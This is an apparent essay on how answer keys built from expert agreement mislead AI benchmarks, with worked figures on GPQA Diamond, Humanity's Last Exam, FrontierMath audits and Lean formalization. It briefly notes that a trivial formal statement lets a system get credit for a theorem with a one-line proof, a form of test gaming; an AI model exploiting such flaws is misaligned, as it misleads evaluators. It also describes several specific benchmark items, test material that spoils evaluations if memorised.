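Most people say that Philadelphia, a large and historic city, is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask people whether Philadelphia is the capital and what percentage of others will say yes. They then choose the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which they call "surprisingly popular".

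To see why this could work, suppose that 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know both figures but not which applies, and at first they consider both possibilities equally likely. Each person then treats their own hunch as evidence.

- Someone inclined to say yes gives Philadelphia a 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60% chance of being the capital, and so predicts that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% will say yes.
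- Someone inclined to say no gives it a 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 20% chance, and predicts 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

Philadelphia isn't the capital, so in this example 60% of people say yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66% = 73%. Yes is less popular than predicted, so the method correctly chooses no. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes and the average prediction would be 77%, so the method would choose yes.

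Prelec and colleagues also prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always manage this, even when everyone reasons perfectly. They compare the Philadelphia question with one about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, which it is. With suitable assumptions about what people believed beforehand, the two look like this:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
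| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of yes answers | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The first three rows are identical, as in the two stories about question 4. Only the predictions separate the questions.

The method also did well with real people. Across 490 questions, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% on state capitals but only 14% on a set of general-knowledge questions, where people mostly predicted a nearly even split. It also beat the majority vote when dermatologists judged 80 skin lesions as benign or malignant.

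A majority did worse than its average member when art professionals judged whether works were worth more than $30,000. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional was right 30% of the time, but the majority was right only 10% of the time. Each professional had already allowed for expensive works being rare, so adding up their votes counted that allowance repeatedly. The surprisingly popular method corrected for this by requiring only about 25% of the votes to value a work above $30,000.

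The method works only if a minority know the right answer and know that they are a minority. In PsyPost's report, Prelec says "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". Suppose eight of ten chemists say that the pKa of water is 15.74 and expect 95% of chemists to agree. The other two say 14.00. If those two know that organic textbooks give 15.74 and predict that 80% will say it, the average prediction is 92%. The actual figure is only 80%, so 15.74 is less popular than predicted and the method selects 14.00. But if the two have only seen 14.00 in print and predict that 10% will say 15.74, the average prediction falls to 78%, and the method selects 15.74. If all ten say 15.74 and expect everyone else to, the predicted and actual figures match, and the method can't detect the mistake.

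A mistaken minority can also win. Suppose 95 experts are right and expect 99% agreement, while five cranks correctly expect only 95%. The average prediction is 98.8%, which is higher than the actual 95%, so the cranks' answer is surprisingly popular. The theory excludes this case by assuming that people know how the votes would split under each possible truth, which the 95 experts don't.

Prelec and colleagues accept that the method is limited by the evidence people have. In 2019 it could hardly have shown complexity theorists that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was false, because nobody had the faster algorithm that AI systems found in October 2026. The method is also awkward to use with a panel of two or three validators, since with three people the share who say yes can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

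### Discussion

Experts who answer separately can meet afterwards to resolve their differences. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) tested how much this changes the answers. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

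The specialists' consensus was that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of these cases, and a majority vote caught 88.1%. The other 25 (11.9%) were identified only through discussion. The majority had originally seen no disease at all in 22 of them.

Krause and colleagues also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist recorded a likely reason for each of the 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as dust on the lens that looked like disease. Discussion fixes such oversights well because one doctor can point to a spot and the others can look again. It also helped the specialists agree on more precise boundaries between grades.

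However, the design didn't correct errors that all three specialists shared. If they all overlooked the same microaneurysm, they agreed, and the image was never discussed. The consensus also served as the answer key, so the 88.1% measures how often the majority matched the consensus, which may differ from how often the majority was right. For macular edema, a swelling of the central retina, all the graders relied on hard exudates, small yellowish deposits visible in photographs. Discussion couldn't reveal swelling that the photographs didn't show, and Krause and colleagues acknowledge that a proper diagnosis generally needs stereoscopic images or a special scan.

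Discussion can do harm when most people start out wrong. In *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Koriat (2015) gave 40 pairs of students true-or-false geography statements such as "Lima, Peru is west of Miami, Florida". Many people accept this statement because they picture South America directly below North America, but Lima is slightly farther east than Miami. The students answered alone, then discussed each statement with their partner and agreed on an answer.

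| | Right alone | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Statements most students judged correctly | 79% | 89% |
| Statements most students misjudged | 34% | 21% |

Discussion raised the students' confidence on both kinds of statement but made them less accurate on the misleading ones. When they later answered alone again, they got only 26% of those right. Pairs who started with the same answer kept it about 90% of the time. In a similar experiment on the lengths of lines, pairs who agreed at the start always kept their answer.

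The participants were students, and the statements were chosen to mislead. Two chemists with time to look up the value should do better, but if both remember 15.74, neither has much reason to check.

### Questions that stronger AI models fail

A test maker can also look for odd patterns in the answers that many AI models give to the same questions. If strong models tend to fail a question that weak models pass, perhaps the answer key is wrong. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) develop this idea into a method for flagging suspect questions. They start from the common practice of summarizing a model's performance by its average score. They assume that this score captures everything relevant about the model's ability, so the test measures only one ability. They also assume that among equally able models, success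 on one question is unrelated to success on another.

Under these assumptions, a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty *z* correctly with probability σ(θ − *z*), where the function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. A more able model is therefore more likely to be right on every question, and success on any two questions should never be negatively correlated.

Suppose half the models are weak and half are strong. On an ordinary question, 40% of the weak models and 90% of the strong ones are right. On a question whose answer key is wrong, 60% of the weak models match the key but only 20% of the strong ones do. A model therefore matches the key on both questions (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.2) / 2 = 21% of the time. If the two results were unrelated, the figure would be 0.65 × 0.40 = 26%. Because 21% is lower, the correlation is negative, so the second question looks suspicious.

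Truong and colleagues averaged each question's correlations with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks to human reviewers. On the benchmark where the method worked best, the reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of these questions. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, they found 16 flawed questions that an earlier revision had missed. Such flaws can greatly affect rankings. The earlier revision moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-to-last to second place on GSM8K.

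But a question can be "flawed" without having a wrong key. When Truong and colleagues tried using an AI model for a first check of 100 GSM8K questions, human reviewers found about 30 flawed ones. Of those flaws, 93% were in the automatic marking, such as rejecting "$7.00" because the key had "$7". Only about one of the 30 questions had a wrong key. The reviewers found wrong keys in other tests, including a medical question whose keyed answer was that blood lactate falls during intense exercise, when in fact it rises.

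The method can raise false alarms when a test measures more than one ability, because a model that is good at one may be bad at another. It also misses errors that the models share. If weak and strong models have all learned 15.74 from the same textbooks, a question with that answer key will look easy. Using many models doesn't make them independent, and Kohli's nine AI judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. Truong and colleagues found the method more accurate with more varied models, and they recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations.

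Someone still has to check the flagged questions. An organic chemist reviewing the water question might recognize 15.74 in the key and approve it. Flagging works best when the reviewer looks the answer up or works it out from scratch, and has different training from the people who wrote the key.

### Dissenters' reasons

A test maker who records only the answers can't tell whether the fifth doctor, who often disagreed with the other four, was careless or better informed. Recording the doctor's reasons might settle it. For example, one chemist may answer "14.00" when nine others disagree. If the chemist explains that the others divided by the concentration of water but didn't do the equivalent for any other acid in the table, the test maker can ask the nine whether that is true.

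Good arguments can succeed even when the person making them isn't very confident. Koriat describes experiments by Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues on reasoning problems with provably correct answers. Many people who saw an argument against their answer switched to the correct one, however confident they had been. Groups tended to adopt the right answer if any member had it, even when members with the wrong answer were more confident. But according to other research Koriat cites, the person with the right answer has to understand it well enough to demonstrate it, and the others have to know enough to follow.

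Collecting experts' reasons takes little extra work, since validators have usually thought about the question anyway. Reasons are useful even when the experts agree. If they all cite the same table, the test maker learns that the answer rests on one source and can check it. An agreement filter that drops disputed questions often discards the experts' reasons, along with the best chance of finding out that the majority was wrong.

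Some disputes can't be settled by argument. The cardiologists who doubted encainide and flecainide couldn't prove that the drugs were killing patients, but their doubts were reason enough to run the trial.

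## What happens when test questions are kept only if experts agree?

A test maker who can't look into every dispute can use an agreement filter, which discards the disputed questions. In the earlier four-option example, the filter would keep a question only if two validators both matched the writer's key. Experts in that example are right on 85% of ordinary questions, which make up 90% of the test, and give the popular wrong answer 95% of the time on the other 10%.

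Suppose writers submit 10,000 questions. In rounded numbers, this is what happens to them:

| Type of question | Submitted | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, writer right | 7,650 | 5,527 | 72% |
| Ordinary, writer wrong | 1,350 | 3 | 0.25% |
| Misconception, writer right | 50 | 0 | 0.25% |
| Misconception, writer wrong | 950 | 857 | 90% |
| All | 10,000 | 6,388 | 64% |

The filter reduces the share of wrong keys from 23% (2,300 of 10,000) to 13.5% (861 of 6,388). It removes all but about three of the 1,350 separate errors that writers make, so nearly all the remaining wrong keys are shared errors.

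The two rows with a survival rate of 0.25% cover a writer who slips on a question most experts can answer and a writer who knows something most experts don't. In both cases, each validator has a 5% chance of giving the writer's answer, so both validators give it with probability 0.05² = 0.25%. If the validators are organic chemists, a question about the pKa of water will usually be dropped when the writer gives the correct answer, 14.00, and kept when the writer gives the incorrect answer, 15.74.

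Misconception questions therefore grow from 10% of the submissions to 13.4% of the finished test. A stricter filter wouldn't fix this, and a looser one does slightly better in this example. Keeping every question that at least one of the two validators matches leaves 8,562 questions, of which 12.6% have wrong keys. That rule lets in about 130 slips, but it also keeps nearly 2,000 sound questions that a single careless validator would have eliminated.

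How well the filter works depends mostly on how common misconceptions are. If they make up 1% of submissions instead of 10%, the filter cuts the share of wrong answer keys from 15.8% to 1.4%, which would be good enough for most purposes. But the test maker can't tell from the agreement rate how common misconceptions are, because all three experts agree on 64% of questions in one case and 62% in the other.

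Real submissions also include ambiguous questions. If a question has two equally natural readings, both validators will pick the writer's reading only a quarter of the time, so the filter drops three in four of these questions. It drops fewer of the questions that experts dispute. If a field is split 70 to 30 on a question, the writer and both validators will agree 37% of the time (0.7³ + 0.3³), and 93% of those agreements will be on the majority's answer. Someone who later reads the test will see an answer that three experts endorsed, with no sign that three in ten of their colleagues would have objected.

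An agreement filter removes slips, most ambiguous questions, many unresolved disputes and nearly every question that only one expert gets right. It keeps questions on which experts share an answer, whether that answer is right or wrong.

### GPQA

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry that used this kind of filter. David Rein's team hired experts to write questions that skilled people from other fields couldn't answer even with web access. Two more experts in the question's field then tried each one.

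The work cost about $120,000, with experts earning nearly $100 an hour. Rein roughly estimates 30 minutes for writing a question, 15 minutes for each of the two validators and 20 minutes for each of three non-experts, or two hours per question. This expense probably explains why test makers stop at two validators.

The validators matched the key 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been flawed. But Rein's team read all the responses and found that in 25% of the mismatches, the validator admitted a mistake or described making one. Counting these as agreement adds about 9 percentage points (a quarter of 35), for a total of 74%. An admission is weaker evidence than a blind match because the validator had seen the writer's answer by then and could have been persuaded by it.

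Most AI companies report scores on a subset called GPQA Diamond. A question qualified for Diamond if both validators answered it correctly, or if one did and the other had made a clear, demonstrable mistake. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page that tracks these scores, describes the subset as the 198 most challenging questions and gives the accuracy of PhD experts as 65%, but that figure is for the whole collection.

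Rein puts the share of sound Diamond questions somewhere between 74% and 100%. Expert agreement doesn't guarantee that a question is sound, because validators can match the answer key for a bad reason. He guesses that such false agreement is rare and that the true figure is near the top of the range, but he says this is an intuition and that nobody has measured it.

The guess is plausible, but the lower end of the range isn't a limit. The 74% measures how often experts agreed across the whole collection, including the questions that Diamond leaves out, not how often they were right when they agreed. In the example with a writer and two validators, the experts agree on 64% of questions and are right on 86.5% of those. With fewer misconceptions, they agree on 62% and are right on 98.6%. Diamond could in principle fall below 74%, but only if the experts shared a great many errors.

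The only way Rein could think of to measure false agreement was to have the writer and both validators discuss every question. That would expose cases where they reached the same answer by different arguments, one of them faulty. If all three had relied on the same faulty argument, the discussion would probably make them more confident in their answer.

One Diamond question became notorious after a critic posted it on Twitter. It is about noise in quantum computing, which physicists describe with mathematical objects called Kraus operators. The question refers to the Kraus operators of a quantum *state*, but only the process that changes the state (a quantum channel) has them. The first validator got the question wrong, blamed a careless mistake, and "liked the question a lot". The second pointed out the bad wording, but it stayed because the team revised questions only once, after the first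 validation. Rein says a coefficient was also wrong.

The keyed answer still seems to have been correct. Another physicist told Rein that test-takers could identify it by checking which option met the general conditions any valid answer must satisfy. So the flaw was in the question, not the key, and it was certainly not a misconception that physicists share. The filter missed it because experts are good at working out what a colleague meant to ask.

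### What a score of 96% implies

In October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best score that Artificial Analysis listed on Diamond, 96.3%, which means its answers differed from the key on about seven of the 198 questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had 95.3%.

Rein had suggested treating expert agreement as a ceiling. Models presumably learn to answer sound questions before they learn to give the answers marked correct on flawed ones, so a model that scores above the ceiling must be getting better at predicting question writers' mistakes. He considered this skill interesting in itself. He expected few flaws in Diamond, so he thought scores above 74% still measured scientific ability, but that further gains would increasingly reflect skill at predicting mistakes.

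GPT-6 Astra's score suggests that far fewer than 26% of Diamond's answer keys are wrong, unless the model is extremely good at reproducing the question writers' mistakes. If only 74% of the questions were sound, about 51 would be flawed, and the model would have to match the key on at least 44 of them. Guessing among four options would match about 13.

The second explanation is much more likely for slips. Unless a model memorized the published answers in training, it is unlikely to match a mistyped key, so probably fewer than ten of the 198 keys are slips. This reasoning doesn't work for shared errors. A model that learned chemistry from the same textbooks as the writers can make the same mistake they did, and so match their wrong key without predicting their mistake. Diamond could contain 20 such keys and still produce the same scores.

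### Humanity's Last Exam

*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) from questions that AI models got wrong. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, competing for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question went forward only if the models failed or, for multiple choice, did worse on average than random guessing.

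Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions that the models failed to answer correctly went to human reviewers. Reviewers and organizers narrowed these to 6,000 candidates, then published 2,500 and kept a further set private.

Keeping only the questions that models fail raises the share with wrong answer keys. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard. Suppose 5% of 10,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and the models match the key on 80% of the questions where it is right but only 5% of those where it is wrong. The filter then keeps 1,900 questions with right keys and 475 with wrong ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 20%.

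- Of the 9,500 questions with right keys, the models fail 20%, so 1,900 go forward.
- Of the 500 questions with wrong keys, the models fail 95%, so 475 go forward.

Now 475 of the 2,375 remaining questions have wrong keys, or 20% instead of 5%. If better models match 95% of the right keys, only 475 sound questions go forward, and half the pool has wrong keys. These rates are invented, but in the first example 24% of submissions pass, which is fairly close to HLE's 19% (13,000 of 70,000).

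The models' check lets through different mistakes than an agreement filter does. If the models had learned that the pKa of water is 15.74, their answers would match a key of 15.74 and the question would be dropped as too easy. If a contributor accidentally typed 17.54, no model would match the key and the question would pass. The check therefore tends to let through slips, and errors that experts share but the models have not learned.

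Having experts then answer the questions blind would be a good way to catch the slips. In HLE's first round of review, one to three people with graduate degrees instead scored each question against a rubric and suggested improvements. In the second, organizers and reviewers approved the best questions. Contributors had to supply a full solution, but according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the test, reviewers didn't have to verify all of it if that would take more than five minutes, so a question could get in without anyone but its writer working out the answer.

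### How many of its keys are wrong?

In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, used its agents and human experts to check HLE's text-only chemistry and biology questions. It found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers directly conflicted with peer-reviewed evidence. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse also released a smaller set of vetted questions.

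One of the questions asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The answer key lists oganesson. Only five atoms of it have ever been made, chemists predict that it would be a solid, and some doubt that it is unreactive enough to count as noble. Published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out. This is a flawed trick question, and most chemists asked separately probably wouldn't have answered oganesson.

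Another question looks more like a shared error. It asks how long a single-dose ampule remains usable after being opened in a sterile environment, and the official answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an independent expert think the American pharmacy standard applies the one-hour limit to vials and requires ampules to be used immediately. FutureHouse found a slide from a pharmacy presentation that could easily give the wrong impression, and noticed that AI research tools often repeat the one-hour answer after reading it. Two pharmacists who had seen that slide would also agree on one hour.

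A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer key is wrong. Papers contradict one another, and for 30 years a key that gave the correct count of 46 human chromosomes would have conflicted with nearly all of them. Phan and colleagues got lower numbers than FutureHouse in their own check, where experts disagreed with about 15% of the answers across all subjects and 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question, the 18% rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Phan and colleagues argue that this much disagreement is normal for difficult tests, and that doctors often disagree about complex cases.

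The results depend heavily on how many objections it takes to flag a question. Suppose three reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of sound questions, independently of one another. At least one objects to 27% of sound questions, but a majority objects to only 3%. Flagging every question with a dissenter would therefore make a perfect test appear to have flaws in about a quarter of its questions. Now suppose an answer key is wrong and each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing, again independently. At least one notices 66% of the time and a majority only 22% of the time, so a majority rule would miss most of the wrong keys. Neither rule catches an error that all the reviewers share, because nobody objects to it.

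*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of AI models' reasoning, examined 99 text-only HLE physics questions that needed several steps to solve. In 16 of them, the answer key was incorrect or described something physically impossible.

In the most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review all 2,500 questions on the test, compared the answer keys with several attempts by AI models, and left the final decision to their own experts. Two separate teams proposed corrections for each fixable question. The researchers accepted 668 questions as published, repaired 1,143, and listed 689 as uncertain.

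| Source | Questions checked | Result | What was counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | 29% | Answers in direct conflict with published evidence |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | Expert disagreement |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | Any single dissenting expert |
| Phan and colleagues | All subjects | 15% | Expert disagreement |
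| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | 16% | Incorrect or unphysical keys |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | 73% | Questions not accepted as published |

The 73% includes questions whose answer keys weren't shown to be wrong. Some repairs changed only the written solution, which doesn't affect anyone's score, and the auditors couldn't settle the questions they marked uncertain. Among the questions that failed the first check, the auditors judged 37% of the answers invalid in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they accepted fewer than 30% of the answers but marked most of the others uncertain rather than wrong.

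### What kind of mistakes were they?

Zhai and colleagues also sorted the faults they repaired. Faulty answers were usually incorrect rather than incomplete, vague or badly formatted. This was true of about 70% of them in chemistry, 89% in mathematics and 97% in biology and medicine. Faults in the questions varied more by subject. In computer science, 95% were problems of notation or terminology. In physics, the most common fault (57%) was that the question was ambiguous, contradictory or underspecified.

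Many of the examples look like mistakes that another expert would have caught by answering the question without seeing the key. One key listed damage to the wrong part of the brainstem as the cause of a complete paralysis of the nerve that moves the eye. Another gave a general geometry formula that fails on small cases.

A computer science question is harder to classify. It concerns speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model suggest the next words for the main model to accept or reject. The question asks how often the main model accepts the suggestions when the two models are identical. The acceptance probability is the main model's probability for a word divided by the draft model's, capped at 1, so for identical models it is exactly 1. The original answer key gave "less than 1" because graphics chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles.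 The auditors said this confused theory with hardware, but an engineer who has measured an acceptance rate of 0.99 might reasonably call the question ambiguous.

No fresh group of experts answered the faulty questions blind in any of the audits, so we don't know how many of the wrong keys were shared errors. Given how HLE selected its questions, I expect most were individual mistakes that nobody had time to check.

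The audit would also tend to miss shared errors. Its reviewers had backgrounds similar to the contributors', and its AI checks didn't flag a wrong answer key when the models agreed with it. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem and say they didn't treat agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct.

The corrections raised models' scores by roughly 8 to 12 percentage points on the whole test. On the questions whose wording or answer key had changed, scores rose by 30 to 40 points, with GPT-5.2 going from 14% to 52%. The audit method itself produced some of this increase, because the auditors used disagreement with AI models to find suspicious questions and used the models' answers to draft some of the repairs. Still, experts made the final decisions, and a jump of that size is hard to explain unless many of the original keys were wrong.

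### FrontierMath

FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, had a more demanding review. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a solver has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. If two people independently reach the same answer, it is almost certainly not by luck.

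In *FrontierMath*, Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) explain that expert mathematicians reviewed every problem for correctness and ambiguity. Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample, which found errors in about 5% of the problems, so the error rate for the full set seemed to be similar.

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid and had people check them. On 12 June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. Errors were slightly less common in Tier 4, the hardest problems, where 19 of 50 were corrected or removed (38%), compared with 128 of 300 (43%) in the other tiers.

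If 42% of the problems had errors all along and the second reviewers found errors in 5%, they caught only about one in eight of the flawed problems. The comparison is rough, because Epoch AI added problems after 2024 and may have changed what it counted as an error, but no reasonable adjustment would close the gap between 5% and 42%.

The most likely explanation is that reviewers didn't solve the problems from scratch. When a problem takes days to solve, reviewers will naturally read the writer's solution and check each step, and they can easily miss a case that the writer forgot. The reviewer and the writer then make the same mistake, even though neither held a false belief beforehand. An AI system can attempt every problem from scratch, which few mathematicians have time to do.

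Epoch AI's changelog doesn't show how many of the 147 problems had a wrong key, an ambiguous statement or a missing condition. There is some reason to think few of them involved a misconception common among mathematicians. The problems were new and unpublished, so nobody could have memorized a wrong answer from a textbook, as the organic chemists did. A widely believed but false theorem could still have misled everyone who worked on a problem. An AI system that had learned the same theorem might not have detected the error either, so the audit is better evidence about overlooked slips than about shared false beliefs.

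### Do the rankings survive?

People who defend flawed tests often point out that the errors affect every model. This defence is fairly sound for FrontierMath. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a consultancy's account of the benchmark's update, reports Epoch AI's finding that all models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar.

A test with wrong answer keys can still rank models correctly, as long as no model matches a wrong key. Suppose 42% of the keys are wrong. A model that solves 90% of the problems will score about 52%, and one that solves 80% will score about 46%. The better model still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from ten points to six, so random variation is more likely to hide it.

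HLE's rankings were similarly stable. Zhai and colleagues list scores for seven models, and correcting the whole test didn't change the models' order, except to break one tie. But on the repaired questions alone, the order changed, and GPT-5.2 moved from third to first.

GPT-5.5's score on Tier 4, however, rose from about 35% before the corrections to 72.5% afterwards, according to Digital Applied. The two results come from separate runs with wide margins of error, and the corrections can only just account for the difference. At 35%, the model solved about 18 of the original 50 problems. If it had failed all 12 of the problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and then solved every one, it would have reached 30 of the remaining 43, or 70%. Some of the increase may have come from luck or a change in the test conditions. Still, the old score badly misled anyone who used it to judge how much research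 mathematics AI could do.

Rankings aren't always so robust. DeepSeek-R1's rank jumped after GSM8K was revised. Accidental errors in the answer key tend to lower all good models' scores by about the same amount, because none of them is likely to give the mistaken answer. When experts share an error, some models will have learned it and others won't, and the models that answer correctly lose marks.

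## How can a system that knows more than the experts be scored?

The filtered test from the earlier example shows how many marks a system can lose for answering correctly. Of its 6,388 questions, 5,527 are ordinary questions with correct keys, 857 are misconception questions with wrong keys, and the other four are slips.

A system that is always right matches only the 5,527 right keys, so it scores 5,527 / 6,388 = 86.5%. A system that always gives the experts' most common answer matches those and the 857 wrong keys, so it scores 6,384 / 6,388 = 99.9%, although about 13% of its answers are wrong.

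| System | Right keys matched | Wrong keys matched | Score | Answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5,527 | 0 | 86.5% | 100% |
| Gives the experts' most common answer | 5,527 | 857 | 99.9% | 87% |
| Right on 84.5% of ordinary questions, shares every misconception | 4,670 | 857 | 86.5% | 73% |

The system in the bottom row gets about one in six ordinary questions wrong and has learned every misconception, yet it receives the same score as the system that never makes a mistake.

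A high score on this test is still good evidence that a system does well on the ordinary questions. A system that scores 95% must have answered at least 94% of them correctly, even if it matched all the wrong keys. But the score can't show that the system knows more than the experts, because a system can only score above 86.5% by giving some wrong answers.

Scoring against the experts' answers can also hide progress. Suppose a system is right on 90% of the ordinary questions and shares all of the experts' misconceptions, so it scores 91.3%. Its successor is right on 98% of the ordinary questions and shares only half the misconceptions, so it scores 91.5%. The score rises by only 0.2 percentage points, although the share of answers that are actually correct rises from 78% to 92%.

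The gap shrinks if misconceptions are rare, but the better system still comes second. If misconceptions made up 1% of the submitted questions instead of 10%, the system that is always right would score 98.6% and the one that copies the experts would still score 99.9%, which most people would call a tie.

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this "imperfect gold standard bias" and notes that the new test can look better or worse than it is, depending on whether the two tests tend to be wrong about the same patients. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference usually had little effect on the difference in accuracy between two new tests. The bias was strong only when one new test tended to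 make the same mistakes as the reference and the other didn't.

The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the United States, advised manufacturers in 2007 to describe such results as agreement, not accuracy. A new test will agree poorly with the old one if it is much worse, but also if it is better, and according to the FDA no statistical method can distinguish the two cases. AI developers could easily adopt this wording. "Agrees with chemists on 96% of questions" is a weaker claim than "answers 96% of questions correctly". To claim correctness, they need an answer key that isn't based on expert agreement.

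### What happened to the patients

Doctors often grade knee arthritis from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which came from research on white British patients decades ago. In the United States, Black patients report considerably more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain could come from outside the knee, such as from stress, or the grades could be missing something inside it. Asking more radiologists wouldn't settle this, because they would all use the same scale.

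In 2021, researchers trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 other people. Black patients' pain scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. Adjusting for radiologists' grades of the X-rays reduced the gap to 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9% of it. Adjusting for the network's predictions instead reduced the gap to 6.1 points, so the predictions explained 43% of it.

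The network also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups, so it hadn't simply learned to recognize a patient's race. The X-rays apparently contained information about pain that the standard grades left out. If the researchers had scored the network against radiologists' grades, they would have penalized it for finding that information.

Reported pain is also an imperfect standard. The network explained only 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades, and the researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee it was using. The results also depend on which patients' outcomes are used. When the researchers left Black patients out of the training data, the network explained much less of the racial gap in pain, though still more than the grades did.

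A system can also be scored against the wrong outcome. The suppression of irregular heartbeats misled the cardiologists who prescribed encainide and flecainide, and the trial that exposed their mistake settled only that one question.

Sometimes the experts' own decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a prediction that a suspect will commit another crime. If a judge keeps the suspect in jail because of the prediction, nobody can find out whether it was right. An answer key based only on released suspects would leave out the people judges considered most dangerous.

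### Formal proof

Several mathematical results of 2026 came with proofs in Lean, which a small program called the kernel can check step by step. A false belief does not affect the result of this check, even if every mathematician shares it.

However, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) explains that the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone first has to translate the problem into Lean, and they may leave out a condition or allow only natural numbers where the problem covers all integers.

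For example, a well-known theorem says that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. For sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded, like the numbers from 0 to 1 including both ends. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions:

- The faithful one states that if the set is compact and not empty, it contains a point where the function is at least as high as anywhere else in the set.
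- Another omits "not empty". That makes it false, because an empty set has no points at all.
- The remaining one amounts to stating that for every point in the set, there is a point where the function is at least as high. This is trivially true, since you can pick the same point.

Current translation software accepts all three versions. If a test used the one without "not empty", even a perfect system would fail, because that version is false and can't be proved. If the test used the trivial version, a system would get credit for a famous theorem by writing a one-line proof.

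Experts can all overlook the same mistake. Mathematicians often leave unstated that a set isn't empty, so several of them could approve a formal version that omits the condition. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) discusses a statement meant to hold for both real and complex numbers whose formal version covers only the complex ones. It also reports that one expert-curated benchmark had accepted a formalization that another flagged as defective.

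Software that translates proofs for checking can be least reliable on incorrect steps, which are the ones the check is meant to catch. LeanSide translates students' proofs into Lean to check them. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, and the software silently fixed it because Lean couldn't process the faulty step.

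Formal proof still leaves people far less to check, because a statement may be a few lines long even when its proof takes thousands of pages. But it can't establish whether a drug works or what the pKa of water is.

Some answers are easy to check without a proof, even though nobody knows how to find them. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends testing AI systems on open mathematical problems for which a program can evaluate any proposed solution. It also recommends optimization tasks, such as making numerical software run faster, where a system's score can keep rising after it passes the best human. Epoch AI concedes that such open problems are hard to devise and may not give a simple accuracy figure. Both kinds of test also cover only subjects with a built-in check, so a system could do very well on them and still share experts' blind spots in other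 subjects, such as organic chemists' beliefs about water.

### Asking the experts to look again

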